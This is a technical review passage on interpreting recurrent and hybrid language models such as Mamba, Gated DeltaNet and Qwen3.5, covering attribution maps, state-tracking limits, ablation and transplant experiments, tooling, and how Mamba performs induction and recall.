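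The matrix also covers only the recurrence. It omits the output gate after the recurrence and the short convolution before it, and because of that convolution, each column stands for several tokens. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, multiplied in matrices for the convolution, activation function, gate and normalisation. They derived similar matrices for RWKV and for Griffin, the design behind RecurrentGemma. On the same ARC-Easy test, the score for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba rose from 0.915 to 0.934.

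Zimerman and colleagues then tested maps with parts left out, using an image model whose maps should highlight the object in a picture. The full map classified 79.6% of pixels correctly as object or background, while a map of the recurrence alone reached 72.4%. Leaving out only the convolution reduced accuracy to 70.0%, and leaving out only the gate reduced it to 75.1%. The tests left the model itself unchanged, so they show which parts an accurate map needs but not whether the model depends on them.

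Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, tested maps on a task where the right pattern is known. They trained Mamba models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend on the corresponding token in the original or its close neighbours. They scored how well each map separated these expected links from all others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Mamba-2, the map of the recurrence alone scored 0.79. LaTIM, which divides the whole layer's output into a contribution from each earlier token and measures the size of each contribution, scored 0.98. For Mamba-1, the scores were closer, at 0.84 for the recurrence alone and 0.88 for LaTIM.

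LaTIM is approximate because a nonlinear function called SiLU follows the convolution, and SiLU's output for a mixture of tokens differs from the sum of its outputs for each token. Pitorro and Treviso removed SiLU from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 and continued its training. This made LaTIM exact, and the model translated almost as well as before, with a quality score of 83.3 instead of 83.4. But the exact explanation applies to the modified model, so it is of limited use to someone studying a released hybrid.

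### Why fixed gates make the layer linear

The weights depend on gates, keys and queries, but not on values. If a researcher records all three from one run and holds them fixed, the recurrence becomes linear in its values, so doubling a value doubles its contribution, and contributions from different tokens add up. The same holds for softmax attention when its pattern is fixed. Circuit tracing relies on this property because it divides a model's activity into many small features and follows each feature's contribution from layer to layer, which is only possible if contributions add up. For a recurrent layer, the researcher also has to fix the output gate and the normalisation scale, and either fix or approximate any nonlinearity after the convolution.

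Other decompositions need the same care with normalisation. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) splits a Mamba-1 layer's output into contributions from the individual entries of its state. In Mamba-2 this works only as far as the normalisation after the gate, which rescales the output by a factor that depends on all the entries together.

Fixing the gates also means that the method misses any effect a word has by changing the weights on earlier tokens. Suppose a changed word raises an earlier token's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and its value from 1 to 3. The token's contribution rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. With the weight fixed at 0.8, the change in value accounts for only 1.6. The remaining 0.6 comes from the change in weight, which the method doesn't trace back to the changed word.

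*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces both kinds of change. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces the tokens under study, then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. In the example, it would multiply the change in value by the average weight, 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the change in weight by the average value, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Together these account for the full 2.2. In Gated DeltaNet, the method follows changes in values, keys, queries and gates back through the successive states.

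Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid, by deleting tokens in order of their attributed importance and measuring the effect on the response. Their method did better than FlashTrace, an earlier technique, on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. Both measures involve deleting tokens, so they favour a method that also starts from a deletion. The results show which words in the prompt mattered to the whole model, but they don't show which layer used them.

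### The Mamba-2 state sink

Even an accurate map of where a head is active may not explain what the head does. One test case is the state sink in Mamba-2, which resembles the attention sink in transformers, where many heads put much of their weight on the first token. Since softmax weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere. An output gate on the head can reduce this need. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5's attention layers have such a gate, and cites earlier work in which it reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

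Mamba-2 has no such constraint, but some of its heads compute an unusually large step size at the beginning-of-text marker and at line breaks. The step size controls both how much the existing state fades and how strongly the current token is written into it. In *Detection vs. Execution*, Jiang (2026) asked whether the heads that show this pattern are the ones the model depends on. The study covered Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but no hybrids.

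Jiang measured each head's response to several classes of token and picked out the heads that responded strongly only to the beginning marker. These "specialists" made up 5% of heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, and another 35% responded strongly to two classes. Jiang then zeroed each group's output and compared the increase in loss with the increase from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads. Loss is measured in nats, and an increase of one nat means the probability the model gives the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

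In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, removing the specialists raised the loss on the first tokens of ordinary text by 1.84 nats more than removing random heads did. Removing the heads that responded to two classes, which were about seven times as numerous, raised it by 1.14 nats more. For predicting line breaks, the effect of removing the specialists was 7.42 nats, while removing the larger group did less damage than removing random heads. The first version of the paper concluded that the specialists execute the computation and the larger group only detects boundary tokens.

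Jiang later revised this conclusion and retitled the paper *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. The argument for detection rested partly on how similarly the larger group responded to beginning markers and line breaks, but its similarity of about 0.89 out of 1 was only slightly above the 0.82 to 0.86 reached by random groups of the same size. Jiang also tested a second group, the 254 heads with the highest activation. It shared only 13 heads with the specialists, yet removing it raised the loss by 2.40 nats, compared with 1.70 for the specialists in the same test. The shared heads didn't account for the whole effect. The model therefore depends on at least one other group of heads besides the specialists.

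In another experiment, Jiang kept the specialist heads but removed their special response to boundary tokens, either by setting the input-dependent part of the step size to zero or by replacing it with a typical value. In both Mamba-2 models tested, this changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas zeroing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The large step size identifies heads that matter but accounts for little of their effect, though a researcher who saw only the pattern would naturally guess otherwise.

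The specialists also matter for retrieval. In texts of 1,024 tokens, the intact 2.7-billion-parameter model found a planted item in all 30 trials, but it found none after the specialists were removed. Removing other heads with similarly large step sizes had no effect. In Mamba-1, however, removing a similar control group did as much damage as removing the specialists.

Jiang suspects that the mismatch arises because all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one step size, so a single gate has to serve several purposes. Mamba-1 has a step size for each channel, and its pattern matched the effect more closely. But the two models also differed in head size and training data, so the shared step size may not be the cause. If it is, Gated DeltaNet could show the same mismatch because it also has one decay per head, but Jiang tested no such layers.

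### State tracking

Some computations depend less on which earlier token a layer reads than on how later tokens changed the stored item. The main example is state tracking, which means keeping a condition up to date as tokens change it, such as which of three cups hides a ball after a series of swaps. The simplest case is parity, which is whether the bits so far contain an odd number of 1s.

Gated DeltaNet can solve parity if β can reach 2. Suppose a start token writes the number 1 under a key k, and there is no decay. At every 0, the layer sets β to 0, which leaves the state unchanged. At every 1, it sets β to 2 and the value to 0, which reverses the sign of the stored number. The number is therefore negative when the count of 1s so far is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored number goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1.

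The implied attention matrix describes this poorly. After the last bit, a query equal to k gives the start token a weight of −1 and the four bits weights of 2, 0, −2 and 2. But the bits all have a value of zero, so the whole output comes from the start token, and the bits affect it only by reversing the sign of that token's weight. A plot of the absolute size of each token's contribution would look the same for every string of bits, with only the start token contributing. A method that also traces changes in the gates could attribute some of the output to the bits.

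The eigenvalues of the matrix M determine whether a layer can reverse a sign. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. For Gated DeltaNet, the eigenvalue is α(1 − β) in the direction of the key and α in every perpendicular direction. When α is positive, the first eigenvalue is negative only if β is greater than 1.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) cites a theorem by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent networks with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. To see why, suppose the network stores a single number x, and each 1 changes x to ax + b. Each change in x is then a times the previous change. If a is positive, x never reverses direction, so it can't keep alternating between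 two values as the 1s continue. It can if a is −1, because each change then undoes the previous one.

Most deployed hybrids don't meet this condition. Gated DeltaNet layers usually compute β with a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) lists the sigmoid for a typical DeltaNet layer, and *What Broke & Why* lists it for Qwen3.5. Olmo Hybrid is the exception, because Merrill and colleagues replaced β with 2β in the removal step. They state that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not make this change.

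| Recurrent layer | Hybrids | Factor on an item stored under the current key | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning attention | MiniMax-01 | λ | no |
| Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | Jamba, Nemotron-H, Granite 4.0-H, Falcon-H1 | the decay | no |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 | α(1 − β) | no |
| Kimi Delta Attention, β up to 1 | Kimi Linear | one decay per channel, then removal | no |
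| Gated DeltaNet with 2β | Olmo Hybrid | α(1 − 2β) | yes |

The theorem applies to the recurrent network alone, with one update per bit. Steifer shows that a layer with only positive eigenvalues can still track parity if the prompt writes every bit as two tokens, although the exact result depends on how the model rounds numbers. With this encoding, one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can together solve a task that combines parity with looking up a bit. An attention-only model would need to generate more intermediate tokens as the input grows, and a purely recurrent model would need a larger state. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but Qwen's trained models may not have learned them.

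Negative eigenvalues also don't guarantee that a model learns to track a state reliably. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that layers of this kind can't correct certain errors. In the parity example, two 1s in a row must return the stored number to its starting value. If the number is 1.1 instead of 1, it becomes −1.1 and then 1.1 again, so the error remains, and new errors add to it.

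Chung and colleagues trained small recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to 1,000 tokens and recorded the longest length at which each model stayed at least 90% accurate. The table shows the results for two-layer models. The last task is equivalent to following three cups through a series of rearrangements.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo six | Rearranging three items |
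|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | failed to learn |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Classical nonlinear recurrent network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, which can pull a slightly wrong state back towards the right one. Because of this nonlinearity, the network can't be unrolled exactly into fixed weights on earlier tokens.

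## How can one test what a layer in a hybrid does?

An implied attention matrix shows how a recurrent layer combines earlier tokens, but not whether the model's answer depends on the result. To test that, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and compare its output with the unchanged model's. Most of the evidence on hybrids comes from removal, which switches a component off, and from transplants, which replace a component's activity with activity from a run on another prompt. Probes and truncation help researchers decide which components to test.

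### Probes and truncation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the language of the prompt, from a model's activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. A probe can find much more information in a recurrent state than the model uses, because the probe can combine the state's numbers in any way, whereas the layer reads them only through its queries. *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) reports that the state of one recurrent layer in Qwen3.5-9B contains 524,288 numbers. With so many inputs, a probe can fit a few thousand training examples perfectly by chance, so only its accuracy on new examples is evidence that the state contains the information.

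Researchers use progressive truncation to find the depth at which an answer appears. They keep the layers up to some point, discard the rest and pass the residual stream straight to the model's output stage. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B. They gave the model a dictionary of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. Accuracy stayed at chance until the truncated model included layer 19, an attention layer, and then rose two thirds of the way to the full model's score. Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense rose gradually with depth.

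The jump shows where the output stage can first decode the answer, but an earlier layer may already have held it in another form. Truncation also keeps every layer below the cut, so it can't show what those layers contributed.

### Removal

The simplest way to remove a component is to set its output to zero. Researchers also replace the output with its average over many texts, or with its output on a randomly chosen text. If the model then fails at a task it could do before, the model depended on the component in some way.

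The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's activity. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the options on one scale, using pairs of true and false statements and four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At +1 a component has its normal activity, at −1 it has its activity on the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Suppose a component's activity is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so the neutral value is 5. When the model reads the true statement, setting the activity to zero gives −5 on this scale, far beyond the −1 of the false statement, so it sends a strong signal for the false statement instead of removing the signal.

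*The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that removal also puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use. Later layers receive a residual stream unlike any in training, so the model may fail because they can't handle the unfamiliar input, not because they lack a particular piece of information. In one experiment, *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) emptied a hybrid's Gated DeltaNet states but kept its attention caches. In 237 of 300 answers to questions about a passage, the model began a new system turn, which normally opens a conversation. This breakdown is too general to show what the states had contained.

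Researchers also have to decide how much of a layer to remove. Each layer of Qwen3.5 contains a feed-forward network as well as attention or recurrence, and skipping the whole layer removes both. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference using perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 1,059 when they zeroed only the recurrent outputs of the first three layers in Qwen3.5-9B, and to about 60,000 when they removed the feed-forward networks as well.

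### Removing all layers of one kind

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed either all the recurrence or all the attention from two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B is sequential, with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B is parallel, with a Mamba-2 path and an attention path in each of its 36 blocks. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

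| Model | Intact | Without recurrence | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Removing the recurrence damaged both models far more than removing attention did, but the comparison in Qwen is uneven. Borobia and colleagues skipped whole layers in Qwen, so they also removed 18 feed-forward networks with the recurrence but only 6 with attention. In Falcon, they zeroed one path in every block and kept the other path and the feed-forward network, which makes the comparison fairer. Falcon's perplexity rose 53-fold without recurrence and 3.2-fold without attention.

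The highest figure for Qwen is also a poor measure of how much its recurrent layers matter. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 250,000. Qwen does no better than this uniform guessing when its recurrent layers are removed.

A matched random control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen layers, tests whether the kind of layer matters or only the number. Borobia and colleagues removed 18 random layers from Qwen in each of five trials. Perplexity averaged about 1.75 million, which was worse than when they removed the 18 recurrent layers. Removing 6 random layers gave an average of 41,154, compared with 625 for removing the 6 attention layers. They suggest that removing one kind of layer can do less damage than removing layers at random, but warn that the results for 6 layers varied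 widely.

That average comes almost entirely from one trial, which happened to remove layer 0 and reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350. In those four, removing a random mixture of layers did less damage than removing all the attention layers, although it did more damage when averaged over all five.

Layer 0 is recurrent, so removing all the recurrent layers removes it, while removing all the attention layers leaves it in place. Removing layer 0 with five other layers raised perplexity almost as much as removing all 18 recurrent layers. Layer 0 may therefore account for much of the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of layer in Qwen. One could test this by removing the other 17 recurrent layers and keeping layer 0.

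The position of the removed components also mattered in Falcon. Removing the recurrent paths from the first third of its blocks lowered its score on MMLU, the knowledge test, from 0.568 to 0.255, but removing them from the last third lowered it only to 0.538. Removing attention from the same blocks gave scores of 0.278 and 0.553, respectively.

Mean accuracy on five benchmarks didn't distinguish targeted from random removal:

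| Removed | Targeted | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: 18 recurrent layers | 0.202 | 0.199 |
| Qwen: 6 attention layers | 0.210 | 0.206 |
| Falcon: all recurrent paths | 0.198 | 0.203 |

The intact models averaged almost 0.5. Four of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and the fifth is a set of mathematical word problems, so guessing would give an average of about 0.2. All the damaged models scored roughly that, so accuracy couldn't fall much further whichever layers were missing. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, was an exception. Qwen scored 0.341 on it without attention and 0.268 without recurrence, and Falcon showed a similar difference.

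Borobia and colleagues also compared a hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing 6 random layers multiplied the transformer's perplexity by about 640,000 and the hybrid's by about 5,400. They suggest that in a hybrid, neighbouring layers of the other kind partly compensate for the missing ones. But the models come from different generations and were trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of mixing layer types.

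The experiments show that both hybrids need both kinds of layer, and that Falcon depends more on recurrence than on attention to predict ordinary text. They don't show what either kind computes, or that recurrence matters more for every task. The prompts were much shorter than the texts these models can process, so looking up distant items played little part. *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* found that switching off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B eliminated retrieval but had only a modest effect on general text quality. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, also object to removal tests on standard benchmarks because each benchmark requires several abilities at once, so a lower score can't be traced to any one of them.

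### Redundancy and transplants

A component can affect an answer strongly and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent outputs of the three layers just before layer 19, and accuracy stayed at 100%. However, the share of layer 19's attention on the requested dictionary entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The difference in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) between the correct value and an alternative also fell by half, but later attention layers still found the answer.

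In a transplant, researchers run the model on a donor prompt, record part of its activity and copy that activity into a run on a host prompt. Zeng and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but questions about different words. They copied the output of those three recurrent layers at the last token from the donor run into the host run. In 99% of pairs, the model then answered the donor's question instead of the one in the host prompt.

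The results differ because, after a removal, the backup layers still push the model towards the correct answer and nothing counteracts them. After a transplant, they push towards the host's answer while the copied output pushes towards the donor's, so the experiment shows which has more influence. A strong enough backup can also prevent a transplant from changing the answer. In a 7-billion-parameter Granite 4.0-H model, copying the output of one recurrent block changed the answer in only 3 to 6% of pairs, because a later attention layer still searched for the host's item. Copying the outputs of two blocks together changed it in 90 to 100% of pairs.

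In transformers, recovery after a component is removed is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* described cases where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it isn't a response to damage. Suppose an early component raises the correct answer's logit by 10, and a later one always counteracts this by lowering it by 4. Removing the early component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 6, and the later component appears to have compensated. In their tests, 68 of 81 later components responded in proportion to the early signal, and 52 of these opposed it.

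Transplants have a related weakness, because copied activity that is natural on its own may combine unnaturally with the rest of the host's activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. An unnatural combination is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also trigger computations that natural inputs never do. The model may then give the expected answer in a way it normally wouldn't.

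### Transplanting a recurrent layer's output, input or state

A researcher can transplant a recurrent layer's output, input or state from a donor run into a host run. The output depends on both the state and the query, which comes from the current token's input. Ignoring what the current token writes to the state, an output transplant inserts the result of applying the donor's query to the donor's state. An input transplant applies the donor's query to the host's state, and a state transplant applies the host's query to the donor's state. Zeng and colleagues tried all three on the recurrent layers before layer 19 in Qwen3.5-9B.

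| What they copied | What the test asks | Answers that followed the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the last token | Do later layers use what these layers add here? | 99% |
| Input at the last token | Did the information arrive through the current token's residual stream? | 0% |
| States just before the last token | Had these layers carried the information forward from earlier tokens? | 99% |

The output transplant alone couldn't show where the information came from. The other two tests indicate that the layers had stored which word the question asked about, rather than receiving it at the last token.

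The interventions also differ in how long their effects last. Changing the output at one token does not change the layer's state, so the layer reads the host's information again at the next token. A transplanted state keeps affecting later tokens until the layer erases or overwrites its contents.

The short convolution complicates the comparison. In these prompts, the model's answer begins "The value of mango is", so the requested word is two tokens before the last one, within the range of a convolution that covers four tokens. An input transplant at the last token doesn't replace the host's earlier inputs to the convolution, which may still contain the host's word. Zeng and colleagues describe copying the recurrent states but do not mention these stored inputs. If they copied only the matrices, then the matrices alone were enough to change the answer.

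One can also alter what a single token writes to the state. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) either deleted one token's write in Qwen3.5-0.8B or replaced it with a learned matrix of the same form. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the replacement changed the model's final predictions less than deletion did. But in the one head tested in the 4-billion-parameter model, the replacement did no better than chance.

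### Checking that a copied state works

Villani points out that a complete copy of a recurrent layer's memory in Qwen3.5 includes the matrices, the convolution's stored inputs, and a flag for whether the cache contains anything. The software follows different steps for a cache filled with zeros but marked as initialised than for one marked as empty.

The software can also ignore a restored state without reporting an error. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations use a restored state only when they process one token at a time. If the researcher supplies several tokens together, the layer starts from zero. An experiment meant to keep only the recurrent state then tests a model with no context, and the model's failure looks like evidence that the state contains nothing useful.

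Afendulev and colleagues therefore compare the model's logits with the restored state and with an empty one. In one model the largest difference was 0.0000, which showed that the state had never reached the computation. When they supplied the tokens one by one, the largest difference was 12.1. They warn that a control can't detect this fault if it takes the KV cache and the recurrent state from the same context, because the KV cache alone may produce the right answer.

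Two other checks come from Villani's work, which transferred the memory of Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B. Villani first restored each model's own saved memory and confirmed that its logits stayed exactly the same. After the transfer, the larger model's average loss was 2.37 nats per token with memory from the right document, 3.32 with memory from another document, and 3.25 with no memory, so the benefit depended on the document's content.

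Researchers can cut a KV cache at any earlier token, but a recurrent layer overwrites its state as it processes tokens. *FrontierReplay* (2026) explains that a run can therefore resume only from a position where the software saved the state. Because of this overwriting, Young made a full copy of the cache for each condition. Otherwise, one condition would have altered the next one's starting state.

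### Software

Standard tools attach hooks, small functions that read or change a value as it passes between parts of a model. Recurrent layers usually run in a fused kernel, a single GPU program that performs many steps without returning the intermediate results. A hook can therefore access the kernel's inputs and outputs, but not the state after each token.

TransformerLens, a widely used Python library, now wraps the original Hugging Face models instead of reimplementing each one. It supports 48 architectures, including Mamba, and has adapters for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next. Its Gated DeltaNet module has hooks for the queries, keys and values before and after the convolution, for both gates and for the result of reading the state. It has no hook for the state itself, and while the model generates text, only the layer's input and output are available. In the Mamba-2 module, the convolution's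 output also becomes unavailable during generation.

Both modules can compute a form of the implied attention matrix, but the documented formula for Gated DeltaNet leaves out the delta rule's removal step. It multiplies the match between query and key by β and the decays. In the earlier example with three writes, this formula would give a query equal to k₂ the weights 0.6, 1 and 0.6, whereas the exact weights are −0.384, 0.64 and 0.6. The output would be 8.2, as under the additive rule, instead of 2.92. The documentation warns about a different approximation, which concerns the lengths of queries and keys.

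Another Python library, nnsight, works with any PyTorch model, so it can run hybrids without a special adapter. It also lets researchers skip modules and access values inside a module's code, though it can't recover values that a fused kernel never returns.

*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a tool for faster work on large models. The tool has 34 standard hook points, and the announcement uses the hybrid Qwen3.6-27B as an example but doesn't mention a hook for recurrent states. candle-mi, written in Rust, lets researchers inspect and change such states in RWKV. Two smaller Python packages are hybridlens, for Jamba and Zamba2, and recurrentlens, for Mamba. The first release of recurrentlens didn't include the trained feature dictionaries that its tools are meant to use.

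## Can recurrent layers copy and perform induction?

Recurrent layers can perform induction, and researchers have traced how a small pretrained Mamba model does it. A transformer needs two attention layers for this, but a single Mamba layer is often enough because its short convolution can do what the first attention layer does. Copying a long passage is harder, since the recurrent state has to hold the whole passage.

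### The induction head

Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later. In a transformer, one attention head writes A's identity into B's residual stream, and an induction head at the second A uses this information to find B and copy it.

The two steps need separate layers because a head computes each key from the residual stream at a single position. In the first layer, the residual stream at B contains nothing about A, so no query could pick out B as the token that followed A.

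*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies induction heads with a prefix-matching score. This score is the average share of a head's attention that falls on the token an induction head should attend to, measured on random tokens. A recurrent layer doesn't compute attention weights, so it can't contain an induction head by this definition. It may still predict B when A returns, which is the same behaviour without the attention circuit.

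Even in transformers, we can't tell which circuit a model uses just by observing that it copies text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or phrases instead of individual tokens. When they removed the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

Whether induction needs two layers also depends on the design of the attention layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested a "smeared key" model, which mixes the previous token's key into each token's key. When B follows A, B's key then contains information about A without needing an earlier layer to put it there. A one-layer model with this change showed the abrupt improvement during training that accompanies the formation of induction heads, while an ordinary one-layer model did not.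 The short convolution in many recurrent layers mixes tokens in a very similar way.

### How much a fixed state can copy

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* a limit on copying that applies to every model with a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. After such a model has read a string, its state is the only record of that string. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, and each value leads to one output, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. There are Dᴸ possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so if all are equally likely, the model copies correctly with probability at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. It therefore fails more than half the time if its state has fewer than L log₂D − 1 bits. For 300 random letters, L log₂D is about 1,410 bits.

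This limit is far above what most models would need. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same calculation, the 524,288 numbers in one recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B could hold about 470,000 random tokens at 16 bits per number. A real layer can't use its bits that efficiently, because overlapping keys interfere with each other long before it stores that many tokens. The limit also doesn't apply to a hybrid as a whole, since its KV cache grows with the text.

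For comparison, Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings. At each step it takes the last n tokens, finds where the same n tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them. This is induction with a longer match, and it fails only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the string. A transformer they trained to copy seemed to work this way. When they planted repeated sequences in the strings, its accuracy dropped only when the repeats were five tokens or longer.

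They also trained Mamba and transformer models with about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the best transformer copied strings of up to 1,000 almost perfectly, while Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero just beyond the training length.

Mamba did much better when it received the question first. In one task, the models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what came after it. When the short sequence came after the string, Mamba performed poorly on strings longer than those in training, because it had to store the whole string in case any part was needed. It was perfect even on longer strings when the short sequence came first, because it could store that sequence and ignore everything that didn't match.

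The same difference between architectures appeared in pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues gave the models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), networks trained to reconstruct a text from Mamba's states lost more information about mathematical tokens and names of organisations than about other tokens.

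However, part of the gap comes from training. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba learned to copy only within a narrow range of learning rates. The model's shape also mattered. At 150 million parameters, a 24-layer Mamba copied 16% of strings correctly, while a wider 12-layer one copied all of them. A recurrent model's failure to copy therefore doesn't show that its state is too small.

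### Where small models store a pair

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on associative recall to find out how different architectures recall an item. Each text lists key-value pairs and then repeats one of the keys, and the model must give the matching value. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. These keys and values are tokens in the text, not the vectors inside a layer. The texts contained 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Researchers disagree about how well the behavior of models trained on such artificial tasks predicts that of large language models, but these models are small enough that researchers can train and test hundreds of variants.

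Arora and colleagues first corrupted the key by replacing the earlier C with another token. The final C then had no match in the text, and the probability of the correct answer fell to a few percent. Next, they transplanted the residual stream from the original text into the corrupted run at a single position, just before the second layer. The position that restores the answer shows how far the information had travelled by then:

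- If the value token, 3, restores it, the first layer has already moved C's identity there, and the second layer can look it up. This is induction as in a transformer.
- If the final C restores it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- If the earlier C restores it, the second layer still has to do all the work.

The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models with a 256-dimensional residual stream. Based is a recurrent model that alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers, and Hyena is an older design built on long convolutions.

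| Model | Original text | Corrupted key | Restored at earlier key | Restored at value | Restored at final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based store the pair at the value token. Based scores highest at a width of 128, with 98.9%. Its results show that induction across two layers doesn't require softmax attention, since a convolution can perform the first step and linear attention the second. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer has already retrieved the answer at the final key. DeltaNet scores 85.3% at a width of 64 but only 55.5% at 128, so its results may partly reflect how well training went.

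Single-layer models showed the same pattern. One-layer Mamba answered 96% of questions correctly, slightly more than two-layer Mamba, while the one-layer attention model failed.

### How one Mamba layer performs both steps

The test above compares positions between layers, so it can't show what happens inside Mamba's first layer. Arora and colleagues therefore shortened that layer's convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Mamba could still learn the task when the convolution covered two tokens. It failed almost completely when the convolution covered only the current token or was removed, so the layer needs a convolution that reaches at least the previous token.

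Arora and colleagues then repeated the corruption test inside the layer by transplanting the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key, one token after the value. In "A 2 C 3", the layer therefore stores the pair "A 2" when it reads C. They count this as induction because the layer first uses the convolution to associate the key with its value, and later uses the recurrent state to retrieve the value.

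Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out a simple version of this circuit. They reduced Mamba to linear attention with a convolution over two tokens, without gates, decay or nonlinear functions. The circuit works as follows:

1. At each position, the convolution passes on both the previous token and the current one. At the 2 in "A 2", it passes on A and 2.
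2. The layer computes its key vector from the previous token and its value vector from the current one, so it stores 2 under A.
3. When A returns, the layer computes its query from the current token, A. The query matches the stored key and the state returns 2.

When Koren and colleagues trained this simplified model, its weights had almost exactly this structure. The layer compared the current token only with stored previous tokens and took its output only from stored current tokens. The numbers in the state looked random, but projecting them back onto the vocabulary revealed the pairs from the text as entries in a table. A model with only the recurrence and a two-token convolution had nearly perfect recall, while the same model without the convolution failed completely.

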